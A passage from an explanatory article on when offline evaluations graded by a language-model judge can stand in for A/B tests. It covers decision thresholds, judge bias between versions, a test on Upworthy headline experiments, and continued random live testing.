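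Even when the relationship is strong, an eval can replace few live tests. In the 60% example, a team that accepts a 10% risk of shipping a change that has no benefit or does harm can ship when the eval improves by at least 2.94 percentage points. It can drop a change when the eval falls by more than 3.02 points. The first rule decides 14% of changes and the second decides 6%, so the other 80% still need an A/B test.

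The thresholds are also reliable only if the next change resembles the past ones and the judge is equally accurate on both versions. If the judge marks 90% of the old version's good answers as good but only 87% of the new version's, a real improvement of 2 points can appear as a loss of 0.25 points. Grading more answers would reduce the random error but not this bias.

Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the online outcome was clicks. After correction for noise, the ratings explained only 2.3% of the variation in clicks. To skip its A/B test, a headline would have needed to gain 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every change still required a test. Clear headlines aren't necessarily the ones people click, so this is a poor test of evals in general, but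 it does show that the method didn't let changes ship on weak evidence.

When a company ships changes without A/B tests, it doesn't see their online effects. If changes with good eval results stopped doing well online, the remaining A/B tests might not show it. Schultzberg proposes still running live experiments on a random share of the changes that pass the eval.
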